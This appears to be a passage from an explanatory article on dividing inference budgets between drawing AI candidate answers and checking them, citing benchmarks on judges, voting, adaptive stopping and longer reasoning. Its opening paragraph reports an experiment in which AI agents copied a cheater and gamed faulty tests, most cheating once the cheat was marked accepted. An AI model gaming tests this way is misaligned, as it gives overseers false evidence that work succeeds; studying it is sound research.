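Warnings from honest agents worked better than rejection. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. That number fell to 12 with one warning that named the faulty test and the rule, and to 2 with two warnings. But once the cheat was marked as accepted in the record, 82 per cent of agents cheated despite a warning. These experiments made cheating unusually tempting because no honest solution could pass every test. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of them. When the agents in the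 large networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 followed the rule.

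## How should a budget be split between drawing candidates and checking them?

The best split depends on where the system fails. If most failures come from pools without a correct candidate, the budget should go toward better or more varied candidates. If the pool usually contains a correct candidate that the selector misses, it should go toward checking. A small trial on problems with known answers can show which failure is more common.

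### Finding the limiting factor

An operator might draw sixteen candidates for each of 200 problems, compute coverage at several pool sizes with the pass@k formula, and run the selector on random subsets of the same sizes. The table shows two invented systems. Both are right in 40 per cent of single attempts, and their accuracy with larger pools is almost the same.

| System | Candidates | Coverage | Accuracy | Identification | Oracle-gap recovery |
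|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| A | 16 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| B | 4 | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.43 |
| B | 16 | 0.88 | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.31 |

System A's main limit is coverage. With sixteen candidates, it fails on 45 per cent of the problems, and on 42 per cent of the problems the pool has no correct candidate. A perfect selector would therefore add only three points. More candidates of the same kind would not help much, since going from four to sixteen raised coverage by only four points. The operator should spend the budget on a stronger model, better tools or agents that make different mistakes.

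System B is limited mainly by identification. Only 12 per cent of its pools lack a correct candidate, but the selector fails to pick the correct one on another 33 per cent of problems. Going from four candidates to sixteen raised coverage by 18 points but accuracy by only two. The operator should go back to four candidates and use the rest of the budget for checks. If a check uses as much of the budget as a candidate, four candidates with three checks each use the same budget as sixteen unchecked ones. Accuracy will improve if the checks raise identification at four candidates from 0.76 to above 0.79, which is the current accuracy (0.55) divided by coverage at four candidates (0.70).

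With 200 problems, each accuracy figure has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the trial is too small to show whether sixteen candidates are better than four. The 33-point gap between coverage and accuracy is much larger than that error and is easily detected.

Before paying for a better selector, the operator should also check whether the current one picked a wrong candidate or failed to return any.

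### When the selector returns nothing

SELF-POT, a benchmark that Yang and colleagues published in October 2026, tests five low-cost models on 350 tasks: 60 mathematics problems, 100 programming problems, 160 workflows across apps and 30 command-line tasks. It counts every model call against the budget, including calls for judging.

In one setup, a model wrote three candidates, then read all three and picked the best. This scored 8.6 percentage points lower on programming than a single attempt. The team then applied other selectors to the same saved candidates. The table combines 500 runs across the five models, and its last two columns are calculated from the published counts.

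| Method | Correct out of 500 | Identification | Oracle-gap recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 419 | – | – |
| Model judge | 376 | 0.82 | −1.13 |
| Model judge with fallback | 437 | 0.96 | 0.47 |
| Public examples | 453 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Perfect selection | 457 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The fallback returns the first non-empty candidate when the judge gives no usable choice, for example because its reply doesn't name a candidate in the required format. This rule uses no extra compute, and it turned the loss of 8.6 points into a gain of 3.6.

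Most of the apparent selection errors were therefore failures of output handling. The judge's runs failed on 81 pools that contained a correct program, and 64 of those runs ended without a valid choice. Even in the 359 pools where every recorded candidate was correct, only 315 runs submitted a correct program. The team added the fallback after seeing the results, but it doesn't use the hidden grades, so an operator could have applied it from the start.

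The best selector used the example inputs and outputs that come with each programming problem. It returned the program that passed the most examples, or the earliest of these if there was a tie. In the 98 pools with both correct and wrong programs, it chose a correct one 94 times, compared with 78 for the judge with fallback. Leaving out the judge also cut the cost of model calls by 12 to 49 per cent, depending on the model.

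Calling the judge only to break ties did not help. Ties occurred in 465 of 498 pools, but in 426 of those every tied program was correct, so the judge's choice could not affect the result. Choosing from all three candidates instead of the first two raised the number of correct programs only from 448 to 453, while raising the cost by between a third and a little over a half.

Mathematics problems have no such examples to run. In 292 complete pools, the judge with fallback submitted 186 correct answers and voting submitted 182. The margin of error on this difference runs from −1.4 to +4.1 percentage points. Voting cost 12 to 21 per cent less. Some losses were selection errors, as when Qwen3-Next produced a correct answer to 38 of 60 problems but its judge picked a wrong candidate on eight of those 38.

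The workflow results are weak evidence about the value of extra planning. Because a model could not undo its actions and try another plan, it drafted several plans, chose one and carried it out. This lowered average accuracy by more than four points, but one model, MiniMax M2.5, failed before reaching the execution stage in 159 of 160 workflows.

Sometimes the budget is best spent on a different model. On programming, GLM-5 solved 87 of 100 problems with three candidates and public examples, at about 31 cents each. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 99 with a single attempt, at 1.3 cents each. On mathematics, Flash with a judge solved 52 of 60 problems at 17.6 cents each, while the stronger Claude Opus 5.5 solved 57 with one attempt, at 10.3 cents each. At Flash's off-peak price, which is about half as much, Flash with a judge is slightly cheaper than Opus but still less accurate.

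Output handling also affected the strong model's score. Opus scored 93 on programming, but six of its seven failed answers used a library that the grading environment lacked. With the library installed, it scored 99.

### How many checks is a candidate worth?

When a model checks solutions by writing out its reasoning, each check can cost more than a new solution. Earlier comparisons often gave voting and checking the same number of solutions and left the checks out of the bill. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, charged for both. If each of S solutions gets V checks, the cost in units of one solution is

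C = S × (1 + λV),

where λ is the length of a check divided by the length of a solution. In their main test λ was 2, so one solution with 32 checks cost as much as 65 unchecked solutions.

The table shows how much more computation checking needed than voting to match the best voting result, and how much more it needed to beat that result by the stated amount.

| Model and test | To match the vote | To beat it | Gain |
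|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH | 8× | 128× | 3.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, MATH | 64× | 512× | 5.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, MATH | 4× | 64× | 1.7% |
| QwQ-32B, AIME 2025 | 4× | 16× | 2.5% |

The sizes of the gains are uncertain, because the MATH tests used 128 problems and AIME 2025 has only 30. But every comparison favoured voting at small budgets. Checking helped only after voting had levelled off, at around 128 solutions in the main test. It helped most on hard problems, where it improved on the vote by up to 30 per cent.

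A small gap between the two most common answers may be one reason. *Adaptive Self-Consistency* (2026) cites proofs that, for a gap of Δ, the number of samples needed grows with 1/Δ² for voting but only with 1/Δ for best-of-n with a verifier. At a gap of 0.05, 1/Δ² is 400 and 1/Δ is 20.

Singhi and colleagues also estimated that, as the budget C grows, the number of solutions should rise as C^0.57 and the number of checks per solution as C^0.39. With ten times the budget, that means about 3.7 times as many solutions and 2.5 times as many checks of each. These exponents come from one small model on one test, and they assume that each check takes a lot of compute. When candidates are long and checks are short, as in Sunkaraneni and colleagues' work on software repairs, checking can take under 3 per cent of the tokens.

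Whether extra checks help depends on the checker's errors. If the checker accepts a share T of correct candidates and a share F of wrong ones, acceptance multiplies a candidate's odds of being correct by T/F. With a large pool, more checks therefore raise accuracy only if they raise T/F.

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, measured the effect with eight model judges and candidates from Llama-3.1-70B. On MATH-500, taking the majority of nine judge calls instead of one raised T from 0.931 to 0.955 but also raised F from 0.507 to 0.534. T/F fell slightly, and accuracy hardly changed. The judges made many of the same mistakes, and a third of all wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight. On GPQA, nine calls cut F by a quarter and raised T by 7 per cent. Accuracy rose by 1.2 points with four candidates and by 4.8 points with 64.

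Iyengar therefore chooses the split from a labelled trial, usually with 32 candidates per problem. The method, SPLIT, estimates how difficulty varies, how often models fail on the same problems and how often checks make the same errors. It then predicts the accuracy of each plan within the budget. On new problems, its choices came within 0.8 points of the best plan in hindsight, while every fixed rule lost at least 2.5 points in some setting.

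One of those rules, which used Singhi and colleagues' exponents, lost about 12 points on MATH. That comparison is harsh because, at small budgets, the rule selected a large model that cost more than the budget and so submitted no answer. In a fairer test of how to divide money between candidates and judge calls, the rule matched SPLIT on MATH-500 and scored 1.2 points lower on GPQA.

The trial only has to rank the plans correctly. On MATH, SPLIT's largest prediction error averaged 11 points, but its chosen plan was only about half a point below the best, because most of the error affected all plans alike. However, the trial must use the model the operator will deploy. When Iyengar used older systems to predict coverage for newer ones, small trials gave estimates that were far too low.

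How strict the check should be also depends on the number of candidates. When a software-repair agent had only one attempt, its success rate fell from 32.5 to 25.1 per cent if a checker rejected patches it scored below 0.5. The checker rejected some correct patches, and the agent had no second attempt to replace them. SPLIT used no check with one attempt, a lenient check with two, and a stricter one with four or more.

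Checking selected candidates can give higher accuracy with fewer calls than checking all of them. *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation via Learned Heuristics over Categorical Structure* (2026) tested this on partly finished solutions to MATH problems. Checking all of them took 64 calls per problem and reached 45.0 per cent accuracy. Filtering out unpromising ones first and varying the number of checks took 44.8 calls per problem and reached 55.2 per cent.

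A different kind of check can also correct more errors than another round of the same reasoning. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, three open reasoning models answered 150 competition problems by majority vote over sixteen answers. The vote was right 78.4 per cent of the time, and coverage was 87.7 per cent. The study then drew eight more answers and let them overrule the vote if at least six agreed on a different answer. More reasoning by the same model changed almost nothing. When the model instead wrote eight programs to compute the answer, they corrected 2.6 votes in every 100 and overturned no correct ones.

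Adding a stronger model's answers to a weak model's improved on the weak model alone, but was no better than a vote among only the stronger model's answers. Combining sixteen answers from the weakest model with eight from a stronger model did worse than using those eight alone.

### Stopping when the answers agree

Drawing a fixed number of answers for every problem wastes samples on problems where the model nearly always gives the same answer. Adaptive stopping draws answers one at a time and stops when the leading answer is likely to stay ahead. *Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples* (2026) describes a simple rule from 2023 that uses only the vote counts of the two leading answers, v₁ and v₂. The rule gives the leader's true share of these votes a Beta(v₁ + 1, v₂ + 1) distribution and stops when that share is very likely to exceed one half. After four identical answers, the probability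 is 0.97. After a count of five to two, it is 0.86, so sampling continues if the threshold is 0.95.

Komiyama and colleagues use a more general rule in *Best-of-∞*, which also allows for less common answers and ones that have not yet appeared. After each new answer, the algorithm

- counts the votes for each of the s different answers so far,
- estimates the probability P that the current leader is the policy's most common answer,
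- computes the Bayes factor, approximately s × P/(1 − P), which measures the evidence for the leader,
- stops if this exceeds a threshold B or if the pool has reached its maximum size.

With two different answers and P = 0.98, the Bayes factor is 2 × 0.98/0.02 = 98. The algorithm would stop if the threshold were 30 but continue if it were 100.

On MATH-500 with GPT-OSS-20B, the stopping rule matched the accuracy of a fixed ten answers per problem with an average of three, and that of a fixed 100 with an average of about ten. The reported saving in computation is two- to fivefold. The rule saves a smaller share of tokens than of answers because it stops earliest on easy problems, where answers are short.

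Komiyama and colleagues prove that the algorithm finds the model's most common answer if the threshold and the maximum are large enough. But neither voting nor a stopping rule can detect a confident wrong majority. If a model gives the same wrong answer 90 per cent of the time, the probability that its first four answers are all that one is 0.66, and in that case the 2023 rule stops. If the correct answer leads a wrong one by 40 per cent to 35, it takes about 800 votes to give the correct answer a 95 per cent chance of winning. The rule draws fewer answers when the model is consistent and more when the vote is close, whichever answer is right. *BARS* (2026) can refuse to answer, but it also bases its decision on the votes, so a wrong answer with 90 per cent of them looks safe. A trial on questions with known answers can at least show how often early stops are wrong.

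The savings are not guaranteed. In tests of two small Qwen3 models on competition problems, *Parallel-Probe* (2026) found that a stopping rule was less accurate than plain voting for the same number of tokens. *When Self-Consistency Hurts* (2026) notes that cutting five samples to two saves at most a factor of 2.5, while not voting at all saves the whole voting budget. *Strategic Self-Consistency* (2026) shows that a dishonest provider can generate and charge for extra answers while making each one look necessary under the rule.

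With a pass-or-fail test, it is natural to stop at the first accepted candidate, although that candidate may be wrong. In Iyengar's simulations on programming problems, stopping there cost 5 to 25 per cent less and gave about the same accuracy. Spending the savings on unsolved problems raised accuracy by about half a point.

### More samples or longer reasoning?

A model can also use extra tokens on a single answer. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) distinguishes extending one chain of thought from writing several solutions one after another. In 2024, Charlie Snell and colleagues divided computation between search and revision according to how difficult each question seemed.

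Generating several short chains of reasoning often works better than forcing one chain to continue. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) gave models 16,000 tokens per problem. Parallel chains were about 22 per cent more accurate than a single chain prompted to keep thinking, and about 47 per cent more accurate than a method that controls the chain's exact length. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) found higher coverage for the same number of tokens when models skipped their long reasoning phase.

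*The Sequential Edge* (2025) reports the opposite result, that successive chains beat parallel ones at equal computation. Its voting method gives more weight to answers with lower entropy, a measure of the model's uncertainty. With six successive chains from GPT-OSS-120B on AIME 2024, the weighted vote scored 56.7 per cent and a plain vote 50.0, a difference of two problems out of 30.

In SELF-POT, asking a model to criticise and revise its own answer had little effect. Over 320 attempts at mathematics and programming problems, revision corrected two wrong submissions and made two correct ones wrong. Two of these four changes came from missing output.

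Token counts also understate the computation needed for long chains, because standard attention, the mechanism that lets a model use earlier text, requires computation that grows with the square of the length. *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) therefore combines parallel attempts with revision. Its system runs sixteen threads, each of which writes a program, checks it several times and revises it if any check fails, for up to sixteen rounds. The system returns the program with the most favourable checks. The team had first trained the model to check programs, which raised the share of approved programs that were correct from about 0.78 to 0.89.

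On 456 hard programming problems, the system's accuracy matched the coverage of sixteen attempts by the underlying model. The system used an average of 7.6 million tokens per problem, whereas sixteen attempts of 120,000 tokens each would use 1.9 million, so most of its tokens went to checking and revising. Because revision also creates new candidates, this result doesn't show that the system always identified a correct candidate when it had one.
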